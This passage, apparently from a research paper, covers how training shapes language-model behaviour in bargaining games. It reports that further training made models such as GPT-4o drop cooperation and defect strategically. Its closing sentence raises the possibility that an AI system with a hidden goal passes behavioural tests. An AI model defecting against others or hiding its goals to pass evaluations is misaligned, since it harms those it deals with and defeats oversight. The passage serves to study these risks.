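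In the two-round version of the ten-unit game, the responder's final readiness to reject in the last round depended on its readiness at the start of training, because training stopped testing that response. The starting point mattered much less when the responder kept receiving low offers. Staging provocations throughout training could therefore make the result depend less on early habits.

Later training can quickly change how language models treat others. For example, when Piche and colleagues trained models on each model's own reward, the models lost their initial tendency to cooperate. GPT-4o originally tended to cooperate whatever the other player had done, but training on a small set of examples made it defect strategically when it moved second. Developers who train an agent to be forgiving should therefore test it again after the last stage of training. However, these experiments measured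 only behavior, and a system protecting a hidden goal might pass the same tests.
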